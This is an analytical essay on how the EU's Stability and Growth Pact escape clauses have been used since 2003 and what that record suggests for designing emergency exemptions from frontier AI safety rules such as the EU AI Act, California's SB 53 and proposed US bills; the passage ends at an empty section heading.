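# The EU's general escape clause and the design of emergency exemptions from frontier AI safety rules

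## The EU's budget rules, their escape clauses and the AI rules in question

The Stability and Growth Pact (the Pact) is the set of EU rules for limiting and monitoring member states' deficits and debts. Since 2011 it has contained a general escape clause, which lets all member states temporarily deviate from its requirements when the euro area or the whole EU suffers a severe economic downturn. The clause was in use from March 2020 to the end of 2023, first because of the pandemic and then because of the war in Ukraine and the 2022 energy shock. Narrower exemptions followed for defence in 2025 and energy in 2026. Over the same years, legislators in Europe and the United States began to write safety rules for the most capable AI models. A government or developer may well want to set some of those rules aside in an emergency, and the budget rules provide a long, well-documented record of how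 authorities use such permission.

### How the Pact works

The Treaty on the Functioning of the EU sets the limits, called reference values, at 3% of GDP for a government's yearly deficit and 60% of GDP for its total debt. A country with a GDP of €500 billion would reach them with a deficit of €15 billion and a debt of €300 billion. The Pact adds preventive surveillance to keep states within these values and a corrective procedure for states that exceed them.

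The EU monitors national budgets through multi-year plans. According to the Council of the EU's *Economic governance framework*, the European Commission sends a spending trajectory to each state above the reference values. The state then writes a four- or five-year plan that sets a path for net expenditure, which is nationally financed spending excluding items such as interest payments and the extra unemployment costs of a recession. States normally have four years to adjust, but can have up to seven if they commit to reforms and investments. A state must reduce its debt ratio by an average of at least one percentage point a year if its debt is above 90% of GDP, or half a point if it is between 60% and 90%. These rules come from a reform that took effect on 30 April 2024. The rules in force in 2020 relied mainly on the structural balance, which is the budget balance corrected for the economic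 cycle and one-off items.

The corrective part is the excessive deficit procedure. The Commission considers opening one when a deficit passes 3% of GDP, or when a state with too much debt strays from its spending path by more than 0.3% of GDP in a year or 0.6% in total. The Commission and the Council also weigh how severe the breach is, how far reforms have come and whether defence spending has risen, so a breach does not automatically lead to a procedure. A state in the procedure because of its deficit must improve its structural balance by at least 0.5% of GDP a year. A euro-area state that fails to act risks a fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, or €250 million for a country with a GDP of €500 billion. States outside the euro also follow the Pact but do not face its sanctions.

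The Commission monitors the budgets and proposes each step. The Council, where the national finance ministers sit, decides. The European Fiscal Board, an independent body the Commission set up in 2015, advises the Commission and assesses how the EU applies the rules, but it has no vote. This arrangement is awkward for escape clauses because the ministers who vote on an exemption belong to the governments that will use it.

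### What an escape clause does, and why "suspension" is the wrong word

An emergency exemption is a temporary release from a rule because of exceptional circumstances. An escape clause is the provision that allows such an exemption. Legislators write the clause in advance so that, when an emergency comes, the law already sets the test for an exemption and gives a body the power to grant it.

The Pact now has two escape clauses. The general escape clause covers every state at once. An activation lasts one year, and the Council can extend it. The national escape clause covers a single state when exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances. The state must request it, the Commission must recommend it, and the Council must agree and set a time limit. Either clause can be used only if doing so does not endanger the sustainability of public finances in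 the medium term.

The general escape clause permits states to deviate from the budgetary path that the Pact would otherwise require. It does not change the 3% and 60% values, because they are set in the Treaty, which an EU regulation cannot amend. States still report their budgets, the Commission still examines them, and the Council of the EU can still open an excessive deficit procedure. Politicians and newspapers often say that the EU "suspended the Pact" in 2020, and even the Council's website describes the clause as "suspending the rules for all member states", but these descriptions are legally inexact.

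An exemption's minimum duties are the obligations that stay in force while it applies. The word "suspension" makes them easy to overlook, but for AI they may matter more than the exemption itself. Waiving a pre-launch test is less risky if the developer must still report accidents and guard the model against theft than if every duty lapses together.

### Frontier AI safety rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI safety rules are the legal or self-imposed duties on their developers, such as risk evaluation, security, incident reporting and conditions for release. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine sets of such rules and proposals up to June 2026. All nine include duties to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks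 found. Nearly all also include protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft. Many also require developers to report incidents.

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers begin a year later. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. It covers large-scale manipulation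 and violations of rights, while the state bills concentrate on events that cause dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, is lighter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a much stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. They don't have to hire an outside auditor, but they must disclose whether they used one. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar design and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires third-party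 evaluation.

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, only bills. In mid-September 2026, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft included a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled. The proposals have since become stricter. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

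They differ most in who does the testing and what happens before a release:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to safety standards that the government sets. It would also allow limits on how fast a developer's capabilities may grow.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release of an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the verification. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.
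- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of it on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

Only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor. The current Congress also ends in early January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

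Companies' own frameworks are the oldest layer. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers committed to publishing such frameworks; CSIS counts 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, with capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. A company can rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, so the framework hardly needs an escape clause. Under SB 53, large developers may still revise their frameworks, but they have to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

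### Two directions of emergency power

A government can use an emergency to block an AI model that the ordinary rules would allow, or to release a developer from duties that would ordinarily apply. The Pact's escape clauses relax budget rules, so their proper counterpart in AI is an exemption from such duties. Most of the recent argument about emergencies and AI, however, has been about blocking models.

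The leading case is a US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its restricted model Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use. By Anthropic's account, reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round those safeguards. The department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. According to DW, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

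The block lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, so the department was improvising with a power that Congress had written for other purposes.

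Trahan's original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have limited how long orders of this kind could last. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would have to state in each order the conditions for ending it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing if the developer requested one. The summary lists no power to relax a developer's duties in an emergency.

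That asymmetry may matter because the two kinds of power create different pressures. Anthropic had a strong reason to want the June order lifted, and worked with the government until it was. A developer with an exemption has no such reason to ask for it to end. The people who bear the added risk might ask, but they are scattered and may not know the exemption exists.

### Exemption, carve-out, delay and non-enforcement

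Rules can also loosen without an emergency exemption, which makes it easy to count the wrong cases as evidence. To avoid this, four things need separate names.

| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency exemption | A temporary release because of exceptional circumstances | The Pact's general escape clause, from March 2020 |
| Carve-out | A permanent exclusion of some actors or uses, with no emergency needed | The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which left out lawful federal activity |
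| Delay | A later starting date for a duty | The SAFE AI Act draft, most of which would take effect only after 18 months |
| Non-enforcement | A breach without consequences, though nobody has granted an exemption | The Council's refusal in November 2003 to take the next steps against France and Germany over deficits above 3% |

These categories can overlap. An exemption that the authorities renew every year comes to resemble a carve-out, and a duty may never begin if they keep extending the delay. But the legal position and the remedy differ in each case. France and Germany were in breach of the rules in 2003, and the Commission took the Council to court over its handling of the matter. A state that ran a large deficit under the general escape clause in 2021 had permission to do so. Counting every occasion on which a government exceeded the 3% limit is therefore not enough to show that emergency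 exemptions tend to spread, because the count would include breaches.

### The question

Does the budget record show that exemptions for exceptional circumstances become routine, and would exemptions from frontier AI safety rules do the same? Testing this against the evidence requires a clear definition of "routine". An exemption becomes routine if the authorities keep extending it after its original reason has faded, grant it for increasingly ordinary reasons, or regularly replace it with another when it ends.

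At first look, the record is mixed. The general escape clause was active for almost four years, longer than the emergency that triggered it. By October 2025 the Council had activated the national clause for 16 states so that they could spend more on defence. But the general clause went unused for more than eight years before 2020, including some bad years for the euro area, and its activation did end. The exemptions that followed were narrower. Which of these facts matters most depends on the reasons for each decision, which can't be inferred from the dates alone.

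There is less research on the AI half of the question. Studies of frontier AI rules usually compare them with one another, as CSIS does, and no study of the parallel with the Pact's escape clauses has become a standard reference. Applying lessons from budget rules to AI therefore needs its own argument, which has to account for two differences. Under the Pact, governments supervise each other, whereas AI rules put companies under a regulator. A state can also pay down its debts later, but harms from AI may be impossible to reverse.

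## Why rules are given escape clauses

Nobody who writes a rule can foresee every situation in which it will apply. A deficit limit with no exceptions would oblige a government to cut spending during a pandemic. Few governments would obey, and the breach would make the next one easier. A limit with easy exceptions fails less visibly, as governments claim an exception whenever the limit is inconvenient, until it no longer affects what they spend. Economists call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility, and have analyzed it mainly for central banks and public debt.

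### Costly overrides and private information

An early model concerns inflation. A government that controls monetary policy is tempted to create surprise inflation to raise output. The public comes to expect this, so the country gets inflation without the extra output. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little to protect output after a bad shock. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) adds an override that lets the government dismiss the banker, but only at a loss to itself. After an ordinary shock, that loss is larger than what the government would gain from dismissal, so the banker can ignore its wishes. After an extreme shock, the gain is larger than the loss, so the banker gives way to avoid dismissal.

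The larger the penalty the government faces for dismissal, the worse things must get before the rule is set aside. With no penalty, the government would get its way every year, while with an enormous one it would never do so, even in a catastrophe.

Budget rules have a further difficulty, because the government asking for leniency knows the most about its own needs and has its own reasons to spend. *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Halac and Yared, 2025) models this problem. In each period, a new government takes office and sees a shock, θ, that raises the social value of spending. Later governments cannot see the shock, or at least do not act on it. Society values spending g at θU(g), but the government values it at αθU(g), where α is greater than 1 because the government also gains privately from spending, for example by doing favours for its own voters. No court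 or supervisor enforces fiscal discipline, so a government is restrained only by how its successors will react.

If governments had no bias toward overspending (α = 1), they would spend the right amount without any limit. If everyone could observe the need for spending (θ), a past crisis would affect later policy only through the debt it left. When governments are biased and only they can observe the need, the best outcome society can achieve involves a deficit limit. Governments respect the limit because breaking it would start a period of overspending by their successors. When θ is high enough, a government may break the limit anyway, because the immediate need outweighs the harm of the precedent. The overspending ends only after another severe shock has pushed borrowing high enough. These swings between restraint and overspending occur only if the bias is large.

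The model has no escape clause, but it helps explain what one is for. A breach does lasting damage because later governments respond to the borrowing, not the need behind it. If an outside body could confirm that the need was real, a government could exceed the limit in a catastrophe without teaching its successors that the limit is optional. But checking takes time and expertise. In a 2020 paper on costly verification, Halac and Yared showed that when checks require few enough resources, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The better-informed party acts freely below the threshold and may go above it only after a check. When checks require many resources, this design is not always best.

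In separate work on limited enforcement, Halac and Yared note that countries break fiscal limits more often when their institutions are weak, when the limits are strict and after bad budget shocks. One would expect this pattern if governments need flexibility but also abuse it.

### An illustration with numbers

The case for an exemption changes over time as the emergency becomes more or less likely to be real. Suppose, as an invented example, that an exemption brings a benefit B if the emergency is real and nothing if it isn't, and does harm H either way. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, the exemption is worthwhile when pB exceeds H, or when p exceeds H/B. With B = 10 and H = 3, the break-even probability is 0.3, so the exemption is worthwhile at p = 0.9, where the expected benefit is 9, but not at p = 0.2, where it is 2.

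Most emergencies fade, so p tends to fall with each renewal. Each grant may also encourage later claims, from the same applicant or from others who saw it succeed. If we set the harm from this, C, at 2, the break-even probability rises to 0.5.

| Decision | p | Net value, pB − H | Net value with later claims, pB − H − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| First renewal | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
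| Second renewal | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| Third renewal | 0.2 | −1 | −3 |

An authority that counts only the direct cost should refuse the third renewal, and one that also counts later claims should refuse the second. But an authority that never revises its initial estimate of 0.9 will find a net gain every time and keep renewing.

The bias in Halac and Yared's model matters here too. An applicant that values the benefit at twice its worth to society compares 2pB with H, and will ask for the exemption at any p above 0.15. At p = 0.2, it applies because it expects a benefit of 4 and a harm of 3, although the expected benefit to society is only 2. This bias is a reason to let someone other than the applicant decide, but in the Council the decision falls to ministers who may need the same favour next year.

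C is the least certain number in the example. Halac and Yared's account of precedent suggests that it is positive, but the history of the gold standard gives reason to doubt this. Larch, Van den Noord and Jonung (2010), in *The Stability and Growth Pact*, cite research by Michael Bordo and others on countries that left gold in exceptional circumstances and later returned without losing credibility. The understanding that they would return made their commitment more believable, so C may be zero or negative for a well-run exemption. H may also change over time, since each further year of borrowing adds to the debt.

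### France and Germany in 2003

The 1997 Stability and Growth Pact had only narrow exceptions. A government with a deficit above 3% of GDP could avoid the excessive deficit procedure if the excess was exceptional, temporary and close to the limit. *Flexibility Clauses in the Stability and Growth Pact* (Micossi and Peirce, 2014) explains that a downturn was normally severe enough to be exceptional only if GDP fell by at least 2% in a year, though a government could argue that a smaller fall also qualified. France and Germany both passed 3% in 2002, during a long but much milder slowdown.

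The Council recommended deficit corrections to Germany in January 2003 and to France in June. By autumn the Commission had concluded that neither country was doing enough. It asked the Council to establish this formally and to give both governments notice, the step before sanctions. It proposed that France cut its cyclically adjusted deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004 and that Germany cut its own by 0.8%. It also proposed moving France's deadline to 2005, one year later than the Council had set.

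The ministers voted on 25 November 2003. Each decision needed two thirds of the weighted votes. The country concerned could not vote on its own case, and states outside the euro could not vote on the notices, but France and Germany could still vote on each other's cases. None of the decisions reached the required majority. The Council then adopted its own conclusions, which welcomed each government's promise to bring its deficit below 3% of GDP by 2005 and held the procedure "in abeyance for the time being". The Commission and the Council wanted the same deadline for France, but disagreed about whether France should be held to it by a formal notice or by its own promise.

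The European Central Bank objected the same day. Its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned that the decision put the credibility of the whole framework at risk. The bank's governors had already thought that the Commission's proposals stretched the rules to their limit.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 it won part of its case. The European Court of Justice held in *Commission v Council* (2004) that it could not annul the Council's failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations, because without a majority the Council had taken no decision. But it annulled the Council's conclusions. The regulation allowed the Council to hold a procedure in abeyance only if the state was complying with the Council's recommendations, and the Council had instead made the pause depend on promises by the two governments. The Council had also changed its earlier recommendations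 without a proposal from the Commission and under the wrong voting rules, according to the Court's press summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004).

The judges accepted that a procedure may stall because ministers cannot agree on the next step. They left open whether the Council might ever have a duty to act. Two days after the ruling, King (2004) observed in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* that the Council still appeared free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. Ministers could not, however, formally pause a procedure on terms they had made up.

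The 2003 dispute is weak evidence that the Pact needed an emergency clause, though people often cite it as proof that the Pact was too rigid. France and Germany were not in an emergency, and a clause for severe downturns would probably not have covered them. Larch and colleagues put more weight on the voting, since governments with similar budget troubles can easily form a blocking coalition. The Council did have a fair argument that lower growth than forecast had made the old deadlines unattainable, and the Commission did not dispute the economic case for later ones. But the Council could not lawfully issue new recommendations without a Commission proposal, and the Commission had chosen to press for notices instead.

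### A looser test in 2005, and a crisis it did not fit

In 2005 the governments changed the rules and, according to Micossi and Peirce, dropped the 2% figure. Any fall in annual GDP could now count as a severe downturn, as could a long period of very low growth with a large accumulated loss of output. A state that had acted on the recommendations it received could also get a later deadline if unexpected economic events had damaged its finances.

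Larch and colleagues think this was the wrong kind of flexibility. It weakened the rules in ordinary years but gave far too little room in a disaster, because however deep the recession, a deficit had to stay close to 3% to qualify for the exception. Disaster came in 2008, and at the end of that year the Commission called on governments to support their economies with temporary spending and tax cuts. The Council endorsed the plan, but the Pact did not allow most member states to follow it, because they had not reached their medium-term budget targets. The Commission still applied the corrective rules as written. By 2009 it was opening excessive deficit procedures against almost every member state, partly because of the stimulus it had encouraged.

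This is a much better argument for an escape clause than the events of 2003. The Commission and the governments agreed that there was an emergency and budgets should respond to it, but the law gave them no proper way to say so. The Commission could at least set long deadlines for correcting deficits, but several of those deficits had resulted partly from what Larch and colleagues call "a concerted violation of the rules".

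They proposed a clause that would serve as an "emergency exit", not a general way out of budget trouble. An independent body, or the Commission itself, would assess the economy and recommend when to suspend and reinstate the rules. They left open how precisely the law should define a qualifying crisis, but argued for a tighter definition if the body was independent more in name than in practice.

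### What the 2011 reform added

In September 2010, the Commission proposed the more modest step of relaxing particular requirements in a severe downturn while leaving the excessive deficit procedure in place. The Treaty lays down the main steps of that procedure, so a clause suspending it would have required a Treaty change. Nobody in charge wanted to try that after the long struggle to ratify the Lisbon Treaty.

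The "Six-Pack", five regulations and a directive adopted in 2011, put this approach into law as the general escape clause. The clause let states leave the path towards their budget targets and allowed the Council to revise its recommendations to states already in the excessive deficit procedure. It never "suspended" the Pact because its drafters had ruled that out from the start.

The same package made enforcement stricter. For euro-area states, most of the Commission's proposals for sanctions would now take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against them. Under the old system, a few reluctant governments could block a step, as in 2003. The reform gave governments more flexibility in a crisis and less in ordinary times, much as Larch and colleagues had recommended.

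The Six-Pack also allowed for exceptional circumstances in a single state. Micossi and Peirce report that in 2013 the Council let Italy postpone its target of a balanced structural budget after a sharp downturn, but turned Italy down in 2014.

### Fines of zero in 2016

The stricter enforcement had its main test in 2016. The Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2016) records that ministers found on 12 July that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action against their deficits and that their efforts fell well short of the Council's recommendations. Portugal had ended 2015 with a deficit of 4.4% of GDP, according to Public Finance Focus' *EU agrees to waive fiscal fines for Spain and Portugal* (2016), and its original deadline for correcting it had been 2013.

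The finding obliged the Commission to propose a fine. The standard amount was 0.2% of GDP, which for Portugal would have been about €359 million. But the regulation also allowed a fine to be reduced or cancelled because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a "reasoned request" from the state. The Commission used this option and recommended on 27 July that the Council cancel both fines, according to its *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). The Council did so in early August. Portugal got until the end of 2016 to correct its deficit and Spain until the end of 2018, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*. EU Reporter quotes Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, as saying that a rigid approach would have been "counterproductive and punitive".

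Unlike the Council in 2003, the Commission and the ministers stayed within the law. They followed the whole procedure, including a public finding of failure, but imposed no fines. The new voting rule made no difference because it protects a strict Commission against lenient ministers, and here the Commission itself proposed leniency.

The general escape clause was already in the regulations but played no part, because neither the euro area nor the EU was in a severe downturn. Spain and Portugal only had to make a reasoned request, which was a far lower hurdle. Enforcement of the Pact therefore weakened in 2003, when there was no general escape clause, and again in 2016, when the clause existed but had not been activated. Anyone who blames later laxity on the use of the clause has to allow for how lax enforcement already was.

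### The IMF's criteria for a well-made clause

In 2020, shortly after the EU activated its general clause for the pandemic, two economists at the International Monetary Fund set out what such clauses should contain. Gbohoui and Medas, in *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, drew on the experience of many countries and listed five elements:

- A limited and clearly defined set of triggering events. These should be outside the government's control and, where possible, defined in numbers.
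- A named authority that activates the clause. The proposal should give the reasons, show that they match the triggers in the law and state how long the exemption will last. Gbohoui and Medas also consider parliamentary approval important.
- A timetable and a procedure for returning to the rule. Panama allows three years and does not require the government to make up for the extra borrowing. Switzerland records extraordinary spending in a separate account, which the government must bring back to zero over six years.
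- An effective control mechanism, such as an independent fiscal council that checks whether the government's forecasts justify the exemption.
- Good communication, so that the public and the markets know the expected size and duration of the deviation and the way back.

An extension should meet the same standards as the first activation, with a revised plan for returning to the rule and new outside scrutiny. In the earlier example, each renewal needs a new estimate of p. The five elements are the judgement of experienced staff, and Gbohoui and Medas do not test statistically whether clauses that have them work better, but they fit the theory well. Defined events and outside control address the applicant's private information and bias, while a timetable and a plan for return limit the damage from precedent.

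Gbohoui and Medas also give examples of governments that avoided a demanding clause. Panama's law would have let the government relax its deficit limit by only 2% of GDP in 2020, so the National Assembly passed a new law that allowed more. Peru's clause set conditions on the path back to the rule, and the government suspended the rule by decree for two years instead of using the clause. A clause can meet most of the criteria on the list on paper and still go unused in a crisis because it is too demanding. The EU's activation had the opposite weakness, because it had no end date and the return to the rules depended on how the economy developed.

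## How the clause was activated in March 2020 and what it lifted

The EU took ten days to activate its general escape clause for the first time, from the Commission's first economic warning on 13 March 2020 to the finance ministers' agreement on 23 March. In 2019, for the first time in almost two decades, no member state had been in the Pact's excessive deficit procedure (European Fiscal Board, 2020). But many governments had not used the good years to build up reserves, and several euro-area states still had much more debt than before the financial crisis.

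### The legal text in force

The general escape clause consisted of six provisions in two regulations, and no single article of the Pact had that name. The provisions are listed in the communication that began its activation, the European Commission's *activation of the general escape clause of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020).

Under Regulation 1466/97, which dealt with preventive surveillance, each state had a medium-term objective for its structural balance and had to move towards it if it fell short. Most could comply by improving the balance by 0.5% of GDP a year, according to the German Council of Economic Experts' *Normalising fiscal and monetary policy after the coronavirus crisis* (2021). In a severe downturn of the euro area or the whole EU, states could be "allowed temporarily to depart from the adjustment path" towards their objective, provided this did not endanger the medium-term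 sustainability of their finances.

Regulation 1467/97 governed the corrective procedure. In a severe downturn, it allowed the Council to set a new budget path for a state already in the procedure, if the Commission recommended it. The Council of the EU's *EGR* (2023), a working paper from the later reform negotiations, notes that this could mean a later deadline for correcting the deficit.

Under both regulations, the 3% limit and the usual examination of breaches stayed in force.

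Regulation 1466/97 also had a narrower exception, in the same sentence as the one for downturns, for an unusual event outside a state's control with a major impact on its public finances. Several states had used it for the costs of refugee arrivals and terrorist threats. The two exceptions are easy to confuse. Tesche (2022), in *Keep it complex! Prodi's curse and the EU fiscal governance regime complex*, gives the "unusual event" wording as the reason for activating the general clause, but the Commission relied on the wording about downturns.

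### From 13 to 23 March

The Commission tried the narrower exception first. On 13 March it published a scenario in which EU GDP would shrink by 1% in 2020, and promised to use the Pact's full flexibility. It would exclude the cost of pandemic measures when judging whether states had complied, after checking which amounts qualified.

This soon looked too small, because it covered only measures linked to the outbreak. Governments also expected to support their economies more broadly and to collect much less tax. On 17 March, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told national leaders that the general clause would soon be activated. Three days later, the Commission published a two-page communication, which now said that output could fall about as much as in 2009 if the health crisis lasted until June or longer. No output data for the pandemic months existed yet, so the Commission relied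 on an "expected" downturn. It concluded that the conditions for the clause were met and asked the Council to endorse this view.

The finance ministers met by videoconference on 23 March and agreed that the conditions for activating the clause were fulfilled. Agence Europe's *Conditions for activating general escape clause of Stability Pact are fulfilled* (2020) reports that diplomats who took part described a discussion without apparent confrontation. In the Council of the EU's *Statement of EU ministers of finance on the Stability and Growth Pact* (2020), the ministers said that support measures should be, as appropriate, "timely, temporary and targeted". The Council's *Video conference of economics and finance ministers, 23 March 2020* (2020) records that they also agreed with the Commission on a "flexible and pragmatic approach" to that year's budget surveillance, because governments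 could hardly produce credible projections. Governments still had to report, but for a while their reports could not contain much reliable information.

It is not entirely clear who activated the clause. The phrase "may be allowed" does not identify who gives permission. The German Council of Economic Experts describes a Commission decision that needed the ministers' approval. The Council of the EU noted in 2023 that some governments wanted activation to remain mainly the Commission's role, as it had been in practice, while others wanted a larger role for the Council. The ministers had issued a statement, not a legal decision with an expiry date, so they would not have to vote again to extend the exemption.

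### What the text and the decisions left open

The two regulations did not specify how far the EU economy had to fall before the clause could be activated. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use of EU fiscal rules escape clause* (2021) reports that the European Fiscal Board nevertheless thought the Pact clearly defined a severe downturn. The 2005 reform had included a definition that counted any fall in annual GDP, but legislators wrote it to decide whether one state's deficit was exceptional. That test would be easy to meet if applied to the whole euro area. Euro-area GDP fell in both 2012 and 2013, and nobody activated the clause.

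In March 2020 this hardly mattered, because the coming recession would have met almost any threshold. It mattered more for deciding when to end the exemption. A definition based on falling GDP can establish that a downturn has begun, but GDP starts rising long before the economy has recovered, so an exemption that ended at that point would end too early. Making it last through the recovery required somebody to decide what counted as recovery. Neither the communication nor the ministers' statement did so, and neither set an end date or a review date. The law required only that the departure be temporary.

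The sustainability condition also received little attention. The Commission quoted it without assessing any state's debt. The ministers came close to treating it as a reason to spend, arguing that decisive action would prevent permanent damage to the economy and therefore to public finances. They may well have been right in 2020, but as a result the exemption's only substantive limit went unchecked at the start.

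### From country-by-country deviations to a general waiver

The Jacques Delors Institute's *Fiscal policy-making in the time of Coronavirus* (2020) quotes an earlier warning in the *Vade Mecum*, the Commission's handbook on the Pact, that activating the clause did "not mean putting the fiscal adjustment on hold indiscriminately". Instead, each state would get a redesigned adjustment path that took account of the downturn.

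The Council gave states general advice. In July 2020 it recommended that they take all necessary measures against the pandemic and return to prudent policies when economic conditions allowed. Its recommendations for 2022, adopted a year later, were still mostly qualitative. Members of the European Fiscal Board concluded in a 2021 VoxEU article that the EU had applied the clause "like a general waiver without real differentiation across countries".

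In 2021, the Council did begin to distinguish between states. It advised those with high debts to keep their budgets prudent and to use EU recovery money for extra investment. The advice had little visible effect. The European Commission's *Public finances in EMU* (2022) shows Belgium, Greece, Spain, France, Italy and Portugal planning to support their economies further in 2022. Some of that support was a response to energy prices and the war in Ukraine, which nobody had foreseen when the Council gave its advice.

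The same publication shows that 25 of the 27 states exceeded the deficit limit of 3% of GDP in 2020, all except Denmark and Sweden. The number fell to 15 in 2021.

In June 2021 the Commission examined whether these deficits still met the Treaty's deficit criterion by being exceptional, temporary and close to 3% of GDP. It assessed the deficits of every member state except Romania, which was already in the excessive deficit procedure.

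| The Commission's finding | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 3 | Bulgaria, Denmark, Sweden |
| Not met: the excess was exceptional and temporary, but not close to 3% | 9 | Austria, Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland |
| Not met: the excess was exceptional, but not close to 3% and not judged temporary | 14 | Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain |
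| Not tested, already in the procedure | 1 | Romania |

The Commission found that 23 states did not meet the deficit criterion. Thirteen of them also failed the debt criterion, according to EUbusiness. The Commission still advised against deciding "at that juncture" whether to place any of them in the procedure. It argued that exceptional uncertainty from the pandemic made it hard to design a credible budget path for several years ahead.

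The Board's members disagreed. In the VoxEU article, they wrote that the EU had customarily opened procedures for clear breaches of the deficit limit, and that the decision not to do so was based on political considerations. They thought the procedure could have given governments medium-term guidance and credibility, and they did not want it to force sudden cuts.

Romania's case gives some support to each side. In the same June 2021 package, the Commission recommended a new path for Romania to correct its deficit by 2024, so it could set a multi-year path despite the uncertainty. But Romania's deficit had already exceeded 4% of GDP in 2019, so the Commission could reasonably treat it differently from states that had passed 3% only because of the pandemic.

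The Commission had stressed in March 2020 that the clause did "not suspend the procedures" of the Pact. Leaving 23 breaches without follow-up was therefore a separate choice, which the Commission justified by the same emergency. The choice was not necessarily unlawful, since the Treaty gives the Commission and the Council room for judgement on when to open a procedure, but it was closer to non-enforcement than to anything in the clause. Anyone who uses 2020 and 2021 as evidence of what escape clauses do should separate the effects of the clause from those of this choice, because a clause with the same wording could have operated alongside 23 mild procedures with long deadlines.

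### One decision, several layers of rules

The March decision also loosened budget rules in national law. Under the Fiscal Compact, a treaty between most EU governments that followed the euro crisis, states had to adopt national balanced-budget rules. The Compact's escape clause refers back to the Pact, and many governments copied this arrangement into their national rules.

In Portugal, activating the EU clause automatically activates the national one. France also needs the approval of its High Council for Public Finances, and Italy that of its parliament, according to the German Council of Economic Experts. Tesche and the Jacques Delors Institute describe the French and Italian clauses as automatic too. The German Council is probably more reliable here because it identifies the body that has to agree in each country. In Austria, the region of Upper Austria had a debt brake with an escape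 clause that followed the national rules, which in turn followed the EU clause.

Other governments had to make their own decisions. Germany's parliament had to vote to suspend the constitutional debt brake and adopt a plan for repaying the extra borrowing. Bavaria's debt brake had no clear escape clause, so the regional government suspended it for at least a year by declaring a disaster. Slovakia's constitutional debt rule had exceptions for war, natural disasters and a steep fall in GDP, but no general clause like the EU's. If Slovakia's debt rose high enough, parliament would automatically have to hold a vote of no confidence, and the toughest sanctions could be suspended, for 24 months, only if the government survived.

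The Jacques Delors Institute favoured close links between the layers because they would prevent a stricter national or regional rule from blocking a joint response. This is an advantage, particularly where regions run the hospitals. But an automatic link also removes a check. Nobody in Portugal had to establish whether the country's situation justified an exemption from its national rule. And if a national exemption also ends when the EU one does, it too has no set end date.

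### The case for the decision

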